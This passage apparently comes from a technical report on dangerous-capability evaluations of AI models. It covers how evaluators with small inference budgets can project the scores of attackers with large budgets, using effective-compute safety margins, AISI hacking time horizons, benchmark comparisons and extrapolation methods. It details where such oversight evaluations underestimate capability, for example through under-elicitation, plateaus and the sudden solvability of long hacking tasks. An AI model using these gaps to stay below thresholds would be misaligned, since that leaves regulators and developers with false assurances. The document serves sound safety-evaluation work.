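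Signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible capability gains after the assessment, ways around the safeguards, and weaknesses in the assessment itself, such as "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments". An effective-compute margin addresses the under-elicitation that comes from a small inference budget. The code doesn't specify the safety margin's size or unit, but developers must describe the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office.

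An appendix to the code requires evaluators to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". It mentions adapting test-time compute (inference compute) as one way to draw out a model's abilities, and requires compute budgets large enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. An evaluator who fully matched the attacker's inference budget would have r = 0 and need no budget correction. The natural reading is that evaluators should match the attacker's budget where they can and use the margin for any remaining gap.

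OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's public summary of how it meets the code. OpenAI treats a one-time attempt to elicit a model's capabilities "as a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" and adds "appropriate safety margins", but doesn't give their size. As an example of its caution, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

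The framework doesn't define "rule out" as a probability. In the hypothetical case, a 23% chance is too high to count as ruled out under almost any reasonable definition, so OpenAI would presumably treat the model as above the threshold. In the capped version of the case, the chance is 6%, and the decision would depend on whether the company sets the cutoff at 5% or 10%.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a cautious first judgment that Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical level of hacking capability. After more evaluations, the company concluded that it did. The wording on margins may change, because later that month OpenAI announced in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those in the nuclear industry.

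Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds, which should flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. The safety buffer is the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level. Google can lower an alert threshold if models improve quickly, or update it after an alert if further analysis shows that the model is still far from the critical level. Google doesn't publish the buffer's size. Its evaluators "seek to apply appropriate" inference compute for each threat, which is a weaker commitment than matching the attacker's compute.

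Google says its evaluations need to be conservative because other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than Google puts into testing it, which is close to what the budget ratio measures. It makes an exception for automated AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than it does, and may judge a model partly by how much it speeds up the company's own work. In this report's terms, r is large for misuse but close to zero for AI research. The exception makes sense for a company that uses its models heavily in its own research, but an outside evaluator with a small budget couldn't rely on it.

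*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which predates both of these 2026 documents, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken mostly from other high-risk industries. It argues that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm it will accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

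That gap makes any safety margin hard to judge. A margin of 8 might be more than enough for a company that accepts a 20% chance of crossing a threshold, but too small for one that accepts 1%. The reviewers assessed written commitments, so companies may have more precise limits in private, but outsiders can't check a projection against a limit they haven't seen.

### What to report

The evaluator should use central values for the inputs wherever possible, and report the central estimate, the range, the chance of crossing the threshold and the assumptions behind them. The developer or regulator can then decide what chance to accept, based on the consequences. For the hypothetical case, the report might include this table.

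| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measured score | 20% of tasks at 2.5 million tokens per task |
| Assumed attacker | Median of 50 million tokens per task, with a 90% range of 3 to 133 times the evaluator's budget |
| Effective-compute margin | About 8, with a 90% range of 2 to 40 |
| Projected score | 38%, with a 90% range of 18% to 64% |
| Chance of exceeding the 50% threshold | 23% |
| The same chance with the second curve formula | 11% |
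| The same chance if extra inference stops helping at ten times the evaluator's budget | 6% |
| Largest sources of uncertainty in the score | Curve error, then the attacker's budget |
| Assumptions that may be too cautious | The model can use any amount of extra inference |
| Assumptions that may be too optimistic | The attacker has no better techniques than the evaluator, and the measured score has no sampling error |

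The last two rows follow the nuclear guide's advice to identify optimistic assumptions as well as cautious ones. Identifying both also helps when several problems come up over time. The guide warns that people may cite the same cautious assumption in answer to each new problem, until the problems together have used up all the caution it provided. Here, the developer can't cite the lack of a cap to offset sampling error, and then again to offset better attacker techniques, without checking that it covers both.

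The EU's code also requires developers to describe foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. For a budget projection, one such condition is a price cut. If the price of running the model halved, an attacker could buy twice as many tokens with the same money. The central projection would rise from 38% to 43%, and the chance of exceeding the threshold from 23% to about 35%, without any change to the model. A report could therefore include the assumed price and the price at which the evaluator should recalculate.

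## Comparing projections with measured high-budget results

An evaluator can test the correction by projecting a small-budget score to a larger budget and comparing the projection with a score measured at that budget. The best data for this are the results AISI published in March and July 2026 and a June study by its researchers McFadyen and colleagues. AISI did not convert budgets into effective compute, but its figures are detailed enough to show what the conversion would have projected.

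### How the June study tested larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, a set of medical questions whose answers an AI judge grades against criteria written by doctors. They added earlier AISI results for ten models on the 71 short hacking challenges and five on The Last Ones, another hacking benchmark. The study covers twelve models and seven benchmarks in total, with caps from 5 million tokens per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones.

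On the five non-hacking benchmarks, each model attempted every task five times with feedback and five times without. With feedback, it learned whether each answer was right, and the run ended at the first correct one. Without feedback, it learned only that its answer had been saved. A model could submit up to 999 answers. Once a transcript passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. The hacking runs all had feedback. The researchers deliberately kept these methods simple and regard the results as a lower bound on what extra inference can do.

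The scores at smaller budgets are simulated from the same long runs. Each run is scored on its best answer up to that budget, so the curves can level off but never fall. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models reached good answers and then made them worse.

### Time horizons on hacking tasks

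In July, AISI reported that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the frontier's 80% time horizon on short hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The budget ratio is 20, so r = 1.30. The exchange rate follows from asking how much effective compute would have had to grow to lengthen the horizon as much at 2.5 million tokens:

1. A sevenfold increase is log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 doublings.
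2. At 2.5 million tokens, the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, so 2.8 doublings take about 13 months, or 1.1 years.
3. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, it grows by 1.1 × log₁₀ g orders of magnitude in that time.
4. Dividing by r gives γ ≈ 0.85 × log₁₀ g.

g is the hardest input to estimate. Anthropic's current policy mentions a ninefold yearly increase, from three times more compute and three times better algorithms, but only to illustrate what it means by double the rate of progress. Ninefold growth gives γ = 0.81.

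Most measured rates are higher. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. For algorithms, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a rate of about 3.5-fold a year from METR's time horizons, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37. This estimate is suitable here because it includes improvements made after pre-training and concerns time horizons, though on software tasks rather than hacking. Multiplying the two rates gives 17.5-fold growth a year and γ = 1.05. The uncertainty in the algorithmic rate alone would allow γ to be anywhere from 0.83 to 1.9.

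Other sources give widely different growth rates. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a deliberately conservative tenfold for effective compute as a whole. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that algorithms improved only 2.1-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 4.1-fold growth in compute that it cites gives 8.6-fold growth in effective compute, so the ninefold example can't be ruled out.

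AISI also found that, for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If doublings take 2.9 months instead of 4.7, a sevenfold increase takes about 8 months and γ is lower. The correction requires the slower trend because it is meant to identify which future model would reach 14 hours on the evaluator's small budget. The steeper trend can be used to estimate which past model would have reached 2 hours on the large budget.

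| Yearly growth in effective compute | Implied γ, trend at 2.5 million tokens | Implied γ, trend at 50 million tokens | Horizon projected with γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold (Anthropic's example) | 0.81 | 0.50 | 11 hours |
| 10-fold (*From AGI to ASI*) | 0.85 | 0.53 | 10 hours |
| 17.5-fold (measured compute and METR-based algorithms) | 1.05 | 0.66 | 7 hours |
| 30-fold (measured compute and Ho and colleagues' algorithms) | 1.25 | 0.78 | 6 hours |
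| 35-fold (Anthropic's 2025 estimate) | 1.30 | 0.82 | 6 hours |

With γ = 0.7, the method would have projected less than the measured 14 hours at every growth rate in the table. At the measured rate of 17.5-fold, it would have projected half that time.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain. It is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more. In May, AISI said that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate a horizon. It also reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time within the cap, which would be odd for a model with an 80% horizon of 2 hours. The 2-hour and 14-hour figures probably come from fitted trend lines rather than from the best single model. If the true figure at 50 million tokens were between 10 and 20 hours, γ would be between 0.87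 and 1.24 at 17.5-fold growth.

A weaker model provides firmer evidence because both of its horizons lie within the range of task lengths. AISI reports that this model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours over the same budgets. This sixfold gain implies γ = 0.97 at 17.5-fold growth, or 0.74 at ninefold growth.

Lyptus Research, which measures AI hacking ability, found an even larger effect. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens. With Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months and effective compute growing 17.5-fold a year, γ is about 1.5. But according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the team reran only the tasks the model had failed, so those tasks got a second attempt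 as well as a larger budget. Counting the tokens from both attempts lowers γ to about 1.3.

A central γ of about 1 therefore fits recent models on hacking tasks better than 0.7 does. In the worked case from the section on uncertainty, using 1 would raise the margin from 8 to 20 and the central projection from 38% to 48%, just below the developer's 50% threshold.

### Where the budget is not the only limit

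AISI also compared how long each task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the tokens needed grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. An hour-long task took millions of tokens, and AISI estimates that week-long tasks take billions.

If running out of tokens were the only reason for failure, a 20-fold increase in budget would let a model complete tasks 20 times as long if token use scaled with task length to the power of 1, or about 70 times as long if the exponent were 0.7. The horizon grew only sevenfold, so models must also fail long tasks for other reasons. A short budget still cuts off the longest tasks first, which explains why the average score can rise smoothly even though each task requires a minimum number of tokens.

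On a single long task, success can rise abruptly with budget. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI reported in May that, with larger budgets, the newer of two Mythos Preview versions completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. An evaluator with a 20-million-token cap would have recorded zero for both, although an attacker needed only a few times more tokens. This is a reason to project the attack's milestones separately, as described earlier.

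### Five benchmarks outside hacking

The next table applies the method to the other five benchmarks, with γ = 0.7, no cap and an assumed capability slope of a = 1. McFadyen and colleagues measured each gain from a typical published budget to their own budget cap. The range after each gain shows the spread across models. Each starting score is the average score at the budget cap minus the gain. HealthBench awards partial credit, so the table uses the median score of its runs, 38 out of 100, as an illustration.

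| Benchmark | Budgets compared (tokens) | Uncapped margin | Measured gain (points) | Measured score | Projected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 66% | 67% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 1.6 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 67% | 71% |
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 5 | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 63% | 68% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 21 | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 42% | 62% |
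| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 90 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 38 | 81 |

On FrontierMath, the projection is about five points too high, which is reasonable for a tenfold extrapolation. This result supports the method only weakly because there are just 12 problems, each worth about eight points. The researchers also warn that newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the projection is 20 points too high. Without feedback, five of the six models stopped improving between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. The projection would have matched the measured score with a usable span of 0.75 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to a plateau at about 360,000 tokens. The gain was nearly twice as large with feedback (15.5 points) as without it (8.3), so the span depends on whether an attacker can check answers.

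TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are poor tests at these budgets because the published limits are already close to the study's caps. At lower budgets, AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two benchmarks by about 25%. The log-odds rose by about 1.0 if this means 25 percentage points, or by about 0.55 if it means a quarter of the original score. The method's projection of 0.7 falls between these values. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same models then gained almost nothing between 16 million and 30 million tokens, so the correction needs a cap.

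### Why the method fails on HealthBench

The HealthBench comparison covers a 625-fold increase in budget. Without a cap, the method converts this increase to 90 times more training compute and projects that the score will more than double, but the measured gain was 0.3 points.

The models had 10 million tokens available but hardly used them. The study's cutoff for repeated answers ended all of the runs without feedback and 99.5% of the runs with feedback. All six models had stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. The correct usable span and projected gain were therefore both zero.

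An evaluator could have found this out without 10-million-token runs, because the curves had already flattened within the published budget. The exact ratio is less certain because McFadyen and colleagues describe the 16,000 tokens as output tokens in one place and total tokens in another. If they are output tokens, the ratio is below 625, but any large ratio leads to the same failure.

Separate attempts did seem to help. When the researchers split the same total budget across ten runs, the share of questions on which at least one run scored above the median rose from 50% to 78%. To benefit, an attacker would have to recognise the best of the ten answers, which is hard for open-ended medical advice.

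Part of that rise may also come from errors by the AI judge. In a check against two stronger judges, the AI judge scored 17% of answers at least 20 points too high and 18% at least 20 points too low. Such errors don't cancel when only the best of several scores counts, although McFadyen and colleagues argue that they cancel on average. If the errors were independent, ten answers would have an 84% chance of including at least one scored at least 20 points too high. The errors tended to cluster on the same questions, so the real effect is probably smaller.

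A larger budget can lower an agent's score. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gave AI agents short, medium and long budgets for estimating redshift, a measure of how far a galaxy's light has been stretched. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. Agents with no extra information about the task fell from −0.43 to −0.71 as the budget grew, apparently because they pursued a wrong approach further. Agents that knew how to use the task's interface improved from −0.61 to −0.38, and those with the full protocol reached the reference score on any budget. The inference slope on this task was therefore negative, positive or zero, depending on what the agent knew at the start. The June study's curves can't show a drop in score because they count each run's best answer.

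AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. Many questions about biological weapons lack quick, reliable feedback, which is another reason not to apply to them a margin from hacking tests.

### Why newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues measured how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens after it began to succeed. They compared this slope with the model's release date using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every newer model has a steeper slope than every older one. The correlation was 0.94 for the short hacking challenges, 0.60 for FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 for SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

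Part of this pattern could come from measuring in percentage points, which understates the gains of weak models near 0%. But newer models also gain more on AISI's time horizons, which don't have this problem.

A long run is useful only if the model stays on course. AISI and Irregular reported in March that many earlier models had plateaued because they lost track of their situation, couldn't recover from failures and planned poorly over long periods. Suppose an older model has a 20% chance of making a fatal mistake in every million tokens, and a newer one has a 5% chance. After 10 million tokens, 11% of the older model's runs are still on course, compared with 60% of the newer model's. Another 40 million tokens would add almost nothing to the older model's results but could still improve the newer one's.

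The newer models also solved harder tasks, and did so more consistently. Harder tasks usually take more tokens, so results from a small budget understate what newer models can do by more than they do for older models.

An exchange rate fitted to older models is therefore likely to be too low for long hacking runs. If AISI's two trends are straight lines, the gain in frontier horizon from a 20-fold increase in budget rose from 2.4-fold to sevenfold in a year. A γ fitted at the start of that year would have been less than half as large, and would have projected a horizon of about 5 hours instead of 14. The change may have been slower, because the model whose horizon grew from 40 minutes to 4 hours gained sixfold, whereas the trend lines imply 3.6-fold for a model at its level.

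Older models can instead make repeated sampling look too valuable, because newer models tended to benefit less from splitting a budget among several runs on all five benchmarks outside hacking. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, by AISI's count. An evaluator should measure γ on the newest models available and state their release dates. Without recent measurements, it makes sense to raise the central value for hacking but not for open-ended questions.

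### Extrapolating directly from cheaper runs

An evaluator can also skip the conversion to effective compute, plot the model's score against its inference budget, and extend the curve. As noted earlier, the capability slope cancels out if the inference slope is known. In March, AISI said evaluators might need methods like this. By July it was developing some, but it still listed as an open question whether lower-budget runs can predict high-budget performance.

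The simplest way to project success rates at higher budgets is to extend a straight line plotted against the logarithm of the token budget. AISI found that each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points to success rates on its hacking tasks, and that about 8% of the tasks were solved only between 10 million and 50 million tokens. It gave the hypothetical example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. Extending that rise by another factor of 25 gives 55% if the line is drawn in percentage points and 78% if it is drawn in log-odds. Both lines fit the same two points, so an evaluator needs results from at least three budgets to choose between them.

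For repeated attempts, there is a better method. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, predicted how many problems a model would solve at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average p isn't enough to predict the score for a whole suite. Suppose the average is 5% and the attacker makes 20 attempts:

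| How success rates vary between tasks | Tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 64% |
| A beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 1.9 | 23% |
| 100% on one task in twenty, zero on the rest | 5% |

Kazdan and colleagues assume that the success rates on individual problems, p, follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1. They fit its two parameters to the number of successes and attempts on each problem, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. They also give more attempts to the hardest problems, which determine how the score grows at large k. To test the method, they made predictions from 10,000 attempts in total and compared them with results from 10,000 attempts on every problem. It did as well as or better than earlier methods for all the models and budgets they tried.

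The usual alternative, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of k, can produce large errors. Suppose the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. Over the first few attempts, this share falls almost as fast as 1/k, and extending that trend to 1,000 attempts gives 0.1% unsolved. The actual share is 5%, because the second term falls much more slowly.

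The beta method assumes that every attempt is a fresh start with a fixed chance of success. It therefore doesn't account for a hacking agent that learns from error messages and adjusts its attack during a run. It also assumes that no task is impossible, so it can overestimate success on tasks the model has never solved.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) show why early progress in long agent runs is a poor guide to later progress. They ran four coding agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, with up to 100 million tokens per session. They compared the best solutions at different budgets using Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means winning ten times for every loss.

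If one side makes n independent attempts and the other makes m, the best attempt is equally likely to be any of them, so the odds that it belongs to the first side are n to m. Ten times more attempts are therefore worth exactly 400 points, which serves as a reference rate. At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget, but in the combined results all four fell below that rate by the largest budgets. Extrapolating from the early gains would have overestimated how well a single long session would do.

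An attacker who can compare results can start a new session instead of accepting the slower rate. On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens among three sessions and scored 264 points higher than with one long session and 355 higher than with ten short ones. A direct extrapolation should therefore use the long run's slope while it is steeper than the slope for independent sampling, then switch to the latter. This evidence comes from tasks with continuous scores, so evaluators still need to check whether it holds for attacks that either succeed or fail.

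Forecasting a single run from its beginning doesn't seem to work yet. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave forecasters, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the first 5–20% of an AI research agent's run. None did better than assuming the score would stay where it was. The agents' progress had long flat stretches, during which the models forecast gains that never came. This is discouraging because predicting a full run from its first 5% is a 20-fold extrapolation, as in AISI's comparison. Several runs of the same task gave more information about whether it had room for improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for ranking tasks by room for improvement rose from 0.42 with two runs to 0.63 with eight. An evaluator could use such a ranking to choose tasks for expensive long runs.

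*EarlyEval* (2026) reduces token use in long runs by stopping each run once its outcome looks predictable, using classifiers trained on past runs with known outcomes. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs with 95% accuracy, saved roughly 30% of tokens, and changed each agent's measured success rate by only 1.1 points on average. It doesn't project scores beyond the tested budget. Classifiers trained on short runs might also stop runs that would have succeeded later, so a high-budget test would miss those successes.

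Simulating lower budgets by replaying finished runs takes even less compute, but it can mislead if the original cap was low. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared to gain almost nothing on Cybench from a larger budget, but cautions that the model's low limit left little high-budget behaviour to replay.

### What data each route needs

| Route | Data needed | When it works best | Main way it goes wrong |
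|---|---|---|---|
| Effective-compute margin | A small-budget score, a recent γ for similar tasks, scores from several related models and a check for plateaus | The evaluator had little time with the new model, but older models have taken the same test | γ comes from the wrong domain or from older models |
| Extending the inference curve | The token count at each success, from runs at three or more budgets | The runs are long enough to show whether progress is slowing | The early slope doesn't last, or a hard task suddenly becomes solvable |
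| Predicting repeated attempts | Success counts from many independent attempts, with the most on hard tasks | Attempts are short and the attacker can recognise success | Agents learn during a run, or some tasks are impossible |
| Measuring at the large budget | Full-length runs on at least a sample of tasks | The attacker's budget is affordable for the sample | The sample is too small or leaves out the hardest tasks |

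Evaluators can try the first three routes on data they already have. With runs of up to 50 million tokens, for example, they can hide everything after 2.5 million, project the score at 50 million, and compare it with the real one. The error roughly indicates how far off another 20-fold projection, to 1 billion tokens, would be. The actual error may be larger, because some tasks only become solvable above the tested range, as The Last Ones did at 30 million.
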